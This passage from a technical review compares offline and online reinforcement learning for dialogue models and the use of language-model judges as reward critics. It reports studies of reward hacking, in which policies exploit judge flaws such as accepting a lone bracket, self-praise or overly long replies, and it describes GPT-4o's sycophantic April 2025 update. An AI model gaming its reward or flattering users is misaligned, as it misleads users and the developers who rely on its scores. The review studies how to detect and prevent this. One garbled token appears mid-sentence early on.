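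By this reasoning, Shea and Yu's method carries a small risk. To speed up training, they kept the weights from falling below a small minimum, and Le Roux and colleagues argue that any minimum above zero for bad answers must eventually lead to degeneration. Pang and He had set a minimum too, but they kept the rewards on their human text from going negative. Shea and Yu made only four passes through the data at a low learning rate, and the conversations they printed contain no gibberish, so the minimum did no visible harm.

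GOLD has a different drawback, because it also weights good replies by their current probability. A word with a probability of 0.9 gets 90 times the weight of one with a probability of 0.01, so training strengthens what the model already tends to say. Pang and He intended this, because they wanted every output to be good even if the model could no longer produce everything a person might write. On a question-writing task, GOLD raised overlap with the human questions from 14.23 to 16.10 BLEU, while perplexity on those questions rose from 29 to 158. Human judges also preferred GOLD's output more often than the supervised model's. This narrowing suits tasks that need one good answer, but it is a的 problem for conversation, which needs variety.

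Shea and Yu saw a related effect on held-out replies from their matched data. GOLD made the contradictory replies less likely, but it also lowered the probability of the typical consistent reply by a smaller amount. The lost probability must have gone to a few favoured replies or to text outside the data, but they did not report which. VaRMI made the consistent replies more likely and nearly doubled the loss on the contradictory ones.

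### Fewer contradictions and more talk about pizza

Shea and Yu trained the 3-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot 3 with each method. They first tested the models on 542 conversations, each with 31 ready-made candidates for the next reply. One candidate was the reply a person had given. Of the other 30, ten followed from the persona, ten were neutral and ten contradicted it. The table shows which kind of reply each model ranked first.

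| Model | Actual reply | Another consistent reply | Neutral | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 26.6% | 29.5% | 13.3% | 30.6% |
| With online training | 27.5% | 30.4% | 10.9% | 31.2% |
| With GOLD | 37.5% | 37.3% | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| With VaRMI | 37.6% | 37.6% | 4.4% | 20.3% |

Random choice would rank a contradictory reply first 32% of the time, and the original model and the online version did hardly better. Both offline methods cut the rate by about a third.

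Ninety people then chatted with either the original model or one of the offline versions for at least seven turns, with 30 people assigned to each bot. They rated the conversation and how well the bot had represented its persona, both out of 5.

| Model | Quality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
| With GOLD | 2.77 | 4.30 |
| With VaRMI | 3.33 | 3.97 |

GOLD's gain in consistency was statistically significant. Its loss of quality was not significant in a standard test on the published averages (p ≈ 0.14), but users' comments support it. Several said the GOLD bot ignored them and talked about its persona, and some found the conversation almost scripted. VaRMI's two gains became significant only after a correction for how strict each rater was. That correction depends partly on assumptions, because each person rated only one bot.

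In one conversation, the GOLD bot's persona was a devout Catholic whose favourite food was pizza. When the user asked how often it went to confession, it replied, "Every time i eat pizza. It is my absolute favorite food." It then said that it was confessing its love of pizza. The VaRMI bot could also get stuck on a topic. When a user asked for advice on what colour to wear to a party, it replied, "What color is the ice cream?"

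These replies are readable but off-topic and repetitive, and they came with a higher rating on the quality that training rewarded. This is a mild form of degeneration. The likely cause is the choice of training replies. Many human replies are unrelated to the persona, and Shea and Yu had removed these. Every rewarded reply expressed a fact from the persona. No reward depended on answering the other speaker, and using prerecorded replies doesn't add that criterion.

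### Why the online baseline doesn't settle the question

The 31.2% for online training is weak evidence against it, because Shea and Yu tested a weak version. They based it on the method of Song and colleagues but left out the naturalness critic, reasoning that this would improve consistency but lower quality. In Song and colleagues' ablation, however, contradictions were rarer with both critics than with the consistency critic alone.

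The remaining critic was a classifier trained on general text, but the test used the stricter standard of *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*. The offline versions learned from labels based on that standard, so their training matched the test more closely than the online version's did.

The online model also didn't write anything in the ranking test. A model could rank the candidates well and still write nonsense, or the reverse. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes experiments by Tang and colleagues in which models trained offline were better at telling which of two replies people preferred, but models trained online wrote better replies.

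Nobody chatted with the online version in the human study either. The comparison therefore can't show that online training degraded the model's language, or that online training would fail with a full set of critics. The online version's scores did not differ significantly from the original model's, so the training may have had little effect.

### Training on pairs of replies

Offline training of large language models now often uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of replies without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which can be turned around to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities. Putting that expression into the usual formula for people's preferences cancels the term $Z$ and gives the loss

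$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $y_c$ is the preferred reply, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. For persona dialogue, *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2025) uses the human reply as $y_c$ and a reply that a model wrote without seeing the persona as $y_r$.

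DPO's loss can fall while both replies in a training pair become less likely, because it depends only on how likely the preferred reply is relative to the rejected one. Suppose both start at 10%, and training takes the preferred reply to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The loss falls because the preferred reply is now ten times as likely as the other, but 14.5 percentage points of probability have moved to replies outside the pair. Fixed data doesn't prevent this shift, even if it makes DPO less prone to reward hacking and instability, as *BiasGRPO* (2026) and others argue.

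*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls a fall in the preferred reply's probability "likelihood displacement". The fall is sometimes harmless, but the paper found that probability can shift to replies with the opposite meaning, even when the model is trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces the problem to the loss, which can lower the rejected reply's probability faster than it raises the preferred reply's. It also describes DPO making replies longer, because people and reward models tend to favour longer replies.

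The reference model in this loss offers less protection than it does in online training. An online KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes, so strange text lowers the reward as soon as it appears. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the recorded pairs. If the policy becomes more likely to write a strange reply outside those pairs, no term in the loss directly penalizes the change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as DPO's main limitation, since the policy can come to write text that looks nothing like its training pairs.

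Fluent training data thus protects a model's language mainly when training raises the probability of that data, as supervised learning and VaRMI's positive updates do. It gives little protection when training mostly lowers the probability of fluent replies, or when a value function has to extrapolate to words outside the data. It also doesn't stop a model from becoming repetitive or ignoring the user if the labels reward something else.

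### Online and offline training since 2025

In the cleanest comparison for chat, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 prompts from ChatGPT users (*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, 2025). The same reward model scored the replies in every run. Each DPO pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to a prompt.

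The DPO runs differed in how often the current policy replaced the model that wrote the replies. In offline training, the starting model wrote all the replies. In online training, the replacement happened after every update, and in the semi-online versions, after every five or ten. The table gives results on two general tests of assistants, with OpenAI models as judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o |
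|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline training helped, but training on newly generated replies helped much more, even when the replies didn't come from the latest policy. When the policy generating the replies was replaced only every 100 updates, chat training became too unstable to use.

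Online training made replies longer because the reward model gave longer replies higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues used a length-adjusted reward to choose which version of each model to keep. Online DPO on chat prompts alone also reduced the model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 47.4% to 35.0%. They did not measure fluency, but high scores from both judges make a collapse into gibberish very unlikely.

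They did track how uncertain the policies were about each next word, as a sign of lost variety. In separate runs on mathematics, uncertainty fell sharply for every method except offline DPO. However, they measured it on the training replies, which for offline DPO came from the starting model, so the measurement would not have shown a loss of variety in the offline policy.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also tried to improve persona consistency, as Shea and Yu had, but got the opposite result. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play a chat partner, a student or a therapy patient. Online training with PPO produced more consistent models than KTO, an offline method, in all three roles. In open conversation, PPO improved consistency by 58.5% over the starting model. They criticised Shea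 and Yu's approach for depending on a small set of human labels, which limits how far it can scale.

The main evaluation in this comparison used the same consistency measure as the reward and did not test fluency or variety separately, so the PPO model could have become as fixated on its persona as the GOLD bot without scoring lower. Abdulhai and colleagues warned that their measure may penalise a character for changing its mind with good reason.

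Offline training can give better results in situations like those in its data. In *Playpen*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model of the same size on conversational games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain others. They tested it on new rounds of those games, games it had not practised, and a standard instruction-following test.

| Training | Practised games | Other games | Following instructions |
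|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 76.9 |
| Supervised | 40.1 | 22.5 | 67.3 |
| Supervised, then offline DPO on single turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 70.8 |
| Online GRPO | 24.9 | 33.9 | 76.7 |

The online model improved least on the games used in training, but it was the only one of the three to improve on other games, and it kept its ability to follow instructions. Some of the DPO model's decline came from the supervised training that preceded DPO. The advantage of online training may depend on model size, because supervised training did improve a 70-billion-parameter model on the other games, and Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO at that size.

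Some developers still train offline because of cost. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO on about 21,000 pairs to avoid the expense of online training for research agents. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) used offline methods for a cooperative communication task, partly for practical reasons, and found that they were not strictly sufficient.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training amplified reward hacking in reasoning models once online training began, so starting offline and finishing online may not be safe. The semi-online schedule avoids a long offline stage. It also lets a developer generate each batch of replies in parallel and read some of them before the next round.

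## Do language-model judges replace separate critics?

Online training still needs something to score each new batch of replies. In current work that is often a language-model judge, a large language model with a prompt that explains what to score. Song and colleagues had to train one network to check consistency and another to recognise natural English. A judge can score consistency, fluency and helpfulness without training for any of them, and a developer can change the standard by rewriting the prompt.

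The policies have changed too. The recurrent networks in the early experiments learned to write from small collections of conversations, whereas a policy today starts as a language model that already writes fluently. It rarely samples gibberish, so online training, which can only reward what the policy samples, has few chances to reinforce it. This weakens the old case for a separate fluency critic, but replies could still get worse in other ways while the judge's score rises.

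### How a judge's answers become a reward

Developers often give the judge a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, the judge marks each criterion $k$ as met ($s_k=1$) or not met ($s_k=0$), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ meets:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

This is another weighted sum, so a reply can still make up for failing one criterion by meeting others.

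A model can write fluently but score fluency poorly. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares two judges with human experts on 1,600 summaries. The experts' median fluency rating was 5, the maximum, for 86% of the summaries. The judges' fluency scores had rank correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30 with the experts' ratings. On a stricter measure, which also counts where scores fall on the scale, both judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. GRPO uses only the differences between replies to the same prompt, so a judge that is uniformly too harsh does little damage. Weak ranking matters more, because the fluency score then adds little reliable information when nearly every reply is fluent.

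Judges do somewhat better on conversation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports reliability between 0.70 and 0.87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness in one set of dialogues. But no model tested was acceptably consistent on every criterion, and prompt wording affected the results.

### Persona consistency from a single judge

Abdulhai and colleagues took the whole reward for their simulated chat partner, student and therapy patient from one judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama much larger than the Llama policy it scored. They defined three measures of consistency. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a speaker's lines that fit the persona:

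$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}J(P,r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the persona, $r_t$ is the speaker's line at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of lines, and $J$ is the judge's verdict, 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Line-to-line consistency compares each line with the same speaker's earlier lines, and a single conflict fails the line. For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the speaker answers them at different points in the conversation. The score is the share of answers that match the persona.

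Only the first measure served as the reward. PPO treated each line as one action, and the judge scored every line. Line-to-line consistency would have been a risky reward. In long conversations, two untrained models drifted from their personas while their line-to-line scores rose, probably because later lines agreed with earlier wrong ones. A policy could also get a perfect line-to-line score by saying the same thing every turn.

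The table gives prompt-to-line consistency after each kind of training. KTO and PPO both started from the supervised model.

| Role | Before training | Supervised | KTO (offline) | PPO (online) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

The 58.5% improvement in open conversation came almost entirely from supervised training, and PPO added 0.001. For the student and the patient, supervised training had no effect or made things worse, and the gain came from PPO. The patient also stayed more consistent in long sessions, scoring 0.877 at 60 lines, compared with 0.571 for the original model.

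The judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. On prompt-to-line consistency, it matched human ratings 75% of the time for the chat partner, 90% for the student and 88% for the patient, while pairs of human raters agreed between 71% and 75% of the time. The averages in the paper's text are lower than those in its tables, but both favour the judge. Thirty of the 75 questions given to the raters used lines from trained models, but the agreement figures don't separate these questions from the rest.

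Some of the judge's verdicts were plainly wrong. One patient's persona was a man with imposter syndrome who plays down his achievements. When the patient said that his father had also played down his accomplishments, and that he had never learned to own his successes, the judge marked the line as inconsistent.

Abdulhai and colleagues describe no reward for fluency. Their main safeguards were a supervised stage before reinforcement learning and an instruction in the prompt to keep lines short. The judge received each line without the rest of the conversation, so it could not penalise a line for ignoring the other speaker or repeating an earlier one. In one conversation from before training, a character from West Virginia copies her partner's sentence about the parks of Duluth word for word, several turns in a row. The judge failed these lines because they placed her in Duluth. The copies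 would probably have passed if her partner had been praising West Virginia.

On AlpacaEval, the trained model won 22.5% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 22.9% for the original Llama, so it kept its general ability to follow instructions. GPT-4o-mini also rated ten conversations for each role. Clarity was high for all three roles, at 100%, 95% and 85%, so the language stayed readable without a separate fluency critic. But the patient scored only 50% for coherence, 40% for adapting to the therapist and 35% for informativeness. Without ratings of the original model in the same role, it is unclear whether training caused these low scores.

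### A small judge and long monologues

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) reports a much worse result on a similar task. The policy, a Qwen model with three billion parameters, read part of an everyday conversation from DailyDialog and wrote the next turn. In some runs it wrote out its thoughts first. The judge was the same model. It compared the policy's reply with what the person had really said next and gave two scores from 0 to 1, one for similar meaning and one for including all the same information. The reward was the sum of the two scores.

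Two people then compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The table also shows the average log-probability each model assigned to real human replies. Values closer to zero mean better predictions.

| Training | Judge's reward | Log-probability of human replies | Wins against human replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Judge | about 1.4 | −4.4 | none |
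| Judge, with thinking | about 1.8 | −10.2 | none |
| Supervised | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Log-probability as reward, with thinking | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's reward rose throughout training while the replies became less like human ones. The low log-probabilities are for human replies, so they don't show that the policy wrote broken English. The replies that Gandhi and colleagues print are readable but far too long. One is a rambling monologue of side issues and repeated worries, and another is full of polite reassurance. Other policies asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word, or offered several possible replies in brackets.

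The reward's design probably encouraged this. When a policy has no access to the human reply, the safest way to include all the information in that reply is to write a great deal. Listing alternatives in brackets is another way to hedge.

Gandhi and colleagues tried to stop the exploits one at a time. Filters removed some of the simpler ones, and a reward based on length led to new ones. All the exploits were less effective against Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge, but the team could not train with it because of its price and rate limits.

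Their KL penalty was so weak that the reference model had almost no influence. The paper's text gives β as 0.001, and its table of settings gives 0.01. Even at 0.01, the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies a reply's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, if it scores 0.1 higher.

The most successful method in the table had no judge at all. It used the probability of the real human reply $y$ to the conversation $x$ as the reward for a thought $z$, relying on the inequality

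$$\log p(y\mid x)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(y\mid x,z)\right]$$

Raising the right-hand side raises a lower bound on how well the model predicts people. The method rewards a thought only if it makes the human reply more likely, and it also trains the model to predict that reply from the thought, so fluency is part of the objective. Stronger KL penalties made training collapse, and the best setting was no penalty. But the method needs a human reply for every prompt, and it teaches a model to resemble people, which developers don't always want from an assistant.

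The two studies differ in too many ways to show that judge size decided the outcome. Abdulhai and colleagues used a judge more than 20 times as large, asked it a yes-or-no question about each short line, and ran a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. Their question also did not reward the policy for writing at length.

### Which errors training finds first

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer can tell in advance which ones matter. Their idea is that a policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces the trick and the judge sometimes accepts it. They call the product of these two rates the trick's exposure:

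$$\text{exposure}=N\times\hat p\times\mathrm{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of replies per training step, here 256. $\hat p$ is the fraction of the starting policy's replies that use the trick, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the fraction of those replies that the judge accepts as correct. A trick that appears in 4% of replies and is accepted half the time receives about five undeserved rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.3% and is accepted 90% of the time receives about 0.7.

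The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with the correct one and supplied the only reward. Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted each of 14 known tricks on 471 problems. The tricks included answering with only an opening bracket, the words "Thought process:" or an unsupported claim to be correct.

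The untrained policy used these tricks in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in a short round of supervised training, with each trick in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated the amounts between runs so that every trick was rare in some and common in others. Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. In six further runs they planted only two tricks, chosen so that the one with the higher exposure was weaker on one of the two rates.

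| Prediction based on | Correct in 12 main runs | Correct in 6 two-trick runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 | 4 |

They also repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one trick. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. Blocking the winning trick delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before another trick replaced it.

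A judge's overall accuracy poorly predicted how often policies exploited it. One judge scored 0.979 on ordinary answers, while the model it was built from scored 0.933. Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. Some newer judges had few exploitable flaws. Essentially the only flaw in one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was that it accepted a lone bracket as an answer.

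Exploitation happened only on hard problems. In a GRPO group of eight where the judge accepts a share $q$ of the replies, each accepted reply gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 1.9 at $q=0.2$ and about 0.7 at $q=0.64$. When honest attempts usually fail, a trick the judge accepts may be the only rewarded reply in its group, so the update strongly reinforces it.

Exposure predicts which trick the model exploits first, but not which one it ends up using. In four of the two-trick runs, the model first exploited the more common trick. By step 300, three of those runs had switched to the other trick, which the judge accepted more often.

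All of this evidence comes from mathematics, one small policy without a KL penalty, and tricks that the researchers planted. The principle still suggests why a modern dialogue policy's exploits tend to be fluent. Such a policy hardly ever writes word salad, so it would rarely be rewarded for it even if the judge accepted it. But it constantly writes reassurance, recaps and follow-up questions, and if the judge overrates any of these even slightly, the policy gets thousands of chances to learn to write more of them.

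### Judges with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built preferences into the reward to study how a policy learns a judge's preferences. One judge scored each reply against a rubric. A second added 0.5 to the reward if the reply contained a single irrelevant feature, which was a specific choice of words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. Because the researchers kept the two scores separate, they could see when the policy began to earn its reward from the feature.

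They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen policy with each feature on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. It did not learn to exploit blessings in the instruction tasks or the fixed format in the medical ones, probably because it rarely produced them there.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Step at which exploitation began | Odds ratio |
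|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Medical | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical | Specific words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means replies with the feature were more likely to be good. Within each task, features with higher ratios became common sooner, perhaps because training reinforced them along with the good replies they appeared in. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern fits canned openers in conversation. A sympathetic phrase often begins a good reply, so training would make it more common well before the model started using it in place of a good reply.

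Exploitation made the policies worse at the task itself. On HealthBench, a test with medical rubrics, the original model scored 42.8, a policy trained without the extra reward scored 47.4, and the self-praising policy scored 36.1. Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, was less sensitive to the damage. The policy that learned to praise itself on instruction tasks scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the original model, even though its score on a strict instruction-following test had dropped from 31.7 to 23.7. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge favored some of the same habits. If so, testing a policy with one language model can miss damage caused by training it with another.

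### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

Better judges make fewer errors of this kind. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models from different companies then checked the judges' work, and a credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it.

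With the weak judge, the share of newly earned credits that were wrong rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits, but the two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. Both accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

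The strong judge did not prevent a second problem, which was that the trained model's medical answers did well when judged with the rubric but poorly without it. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

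Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what rubrics contain. In their rubrics, about 90% of the weight went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors and faults it should avoid. Listing the facts and disclaimers that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could be long-winded or misleading. A judge with a rubric can have both faults described earlier in this report: the critic can misjudge, and the reward can leave something out. A stronger judge helps with the first, but fixing the second requires someone to think of the missing criterion and add it.

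### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed system with several reward signals failed in a similar way. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday the 27th. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

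OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback, which led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said that OpenAI trains its models on a combination of signals that cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

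A new signal can do this without altering the old one. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the two weights add up to one, the flattering reply wins once user ratings carry more than a third of the weight, even though the main signal still ranks the two correctly. These numbers are invented. OpenAI has not published its weights or an experiment that isolates the effect of the new signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

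The tests before release missed the problem. The model did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Such trials track thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so they partly measured the same thing as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when test results are good.

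The replies were fluent, so a fluency critic would have passed them. Having several reward signals did not prevent the failure once their balance had changed. OpenAI did not say whether language-model judges supplied any of those signals, so the episode is evidence about combining rewards but only weak evidence about judges in particular.

### The same bias in every score

There is a good case that one language-model judge can replace several trained critics. The persona study got adequate results with a single question and no fluency reward. Strong judges wrongly give credit far less often than weak ones, and a developer who notices that the prompt lacks a standard can add it the same day.

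The argument against replacing separate critics with a language-model judge is that a single model produces every score, so the scores can share a bias. As with the ensembles discussed earlier, averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. If the judge is biased toward long replies, a longer reply can score higher on all the criteria at once. Separate critics trained on different data would each have their own bias, so a habit that raises one critic's score might not raise the others'.

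A preference for longer outputs is the best-documented bias of this kind, and it is not limited to small judges. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote outputs 30% longer than models that learned partly from rule-based rewards.

Asking about each criterion in a separate call helps only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does this to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one point raises the scores on others. The size of these effects in language models is uncertain. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested language-model judges on school essays and found that none showed more of a halo effect than the more affected of two human raters, though the direction of this comparison depended on the calibration method. Separate calls also can't remove a preference that affects every call. Gandhi and colleagues scored their two criteria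 separately, and long replies still won on both.

Combining all the criteria into one overall verdict is no safer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that judges' scores on the individual criteria could explain between 10% and 74% of the variation in their own overall verdicts. The share was highest for GPT-4o-mini and lowest for a version of DeepSeek-R1. When a judge's share is as low as 10%, a developer can learn little from the rubric about what the policy is being rewarded for.

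Judges may be more useful as an extra critic than as the only one. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a reward model scored conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, and the policy learned the same habits as in single-reply training. A language-model judge then checked every reply against a growing list of these habits and deducted points for each, which reduced the exploitation. A strong judge that is too expensive to run on every training reply can also check a small sample. *Rubric Dropout* does this every 20 steps, using a judge from a different model family, and treats a widening gap between the two judges' scores as a sign of reward hacking.

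Even a perfect judge would miss canned replies if it read one conversation at a time, because it couldn't see that the policy says the same thing in all the others. Song and colleagues' constantly retrained naturalness critic could detect this repetition. Wang and colleagues built a modern counterpart, an agent that reads the training logs and compares early replies with late ones. In their six runs with exploitation, its estimate of when the exploitation began was within 20 steps on average. Monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.
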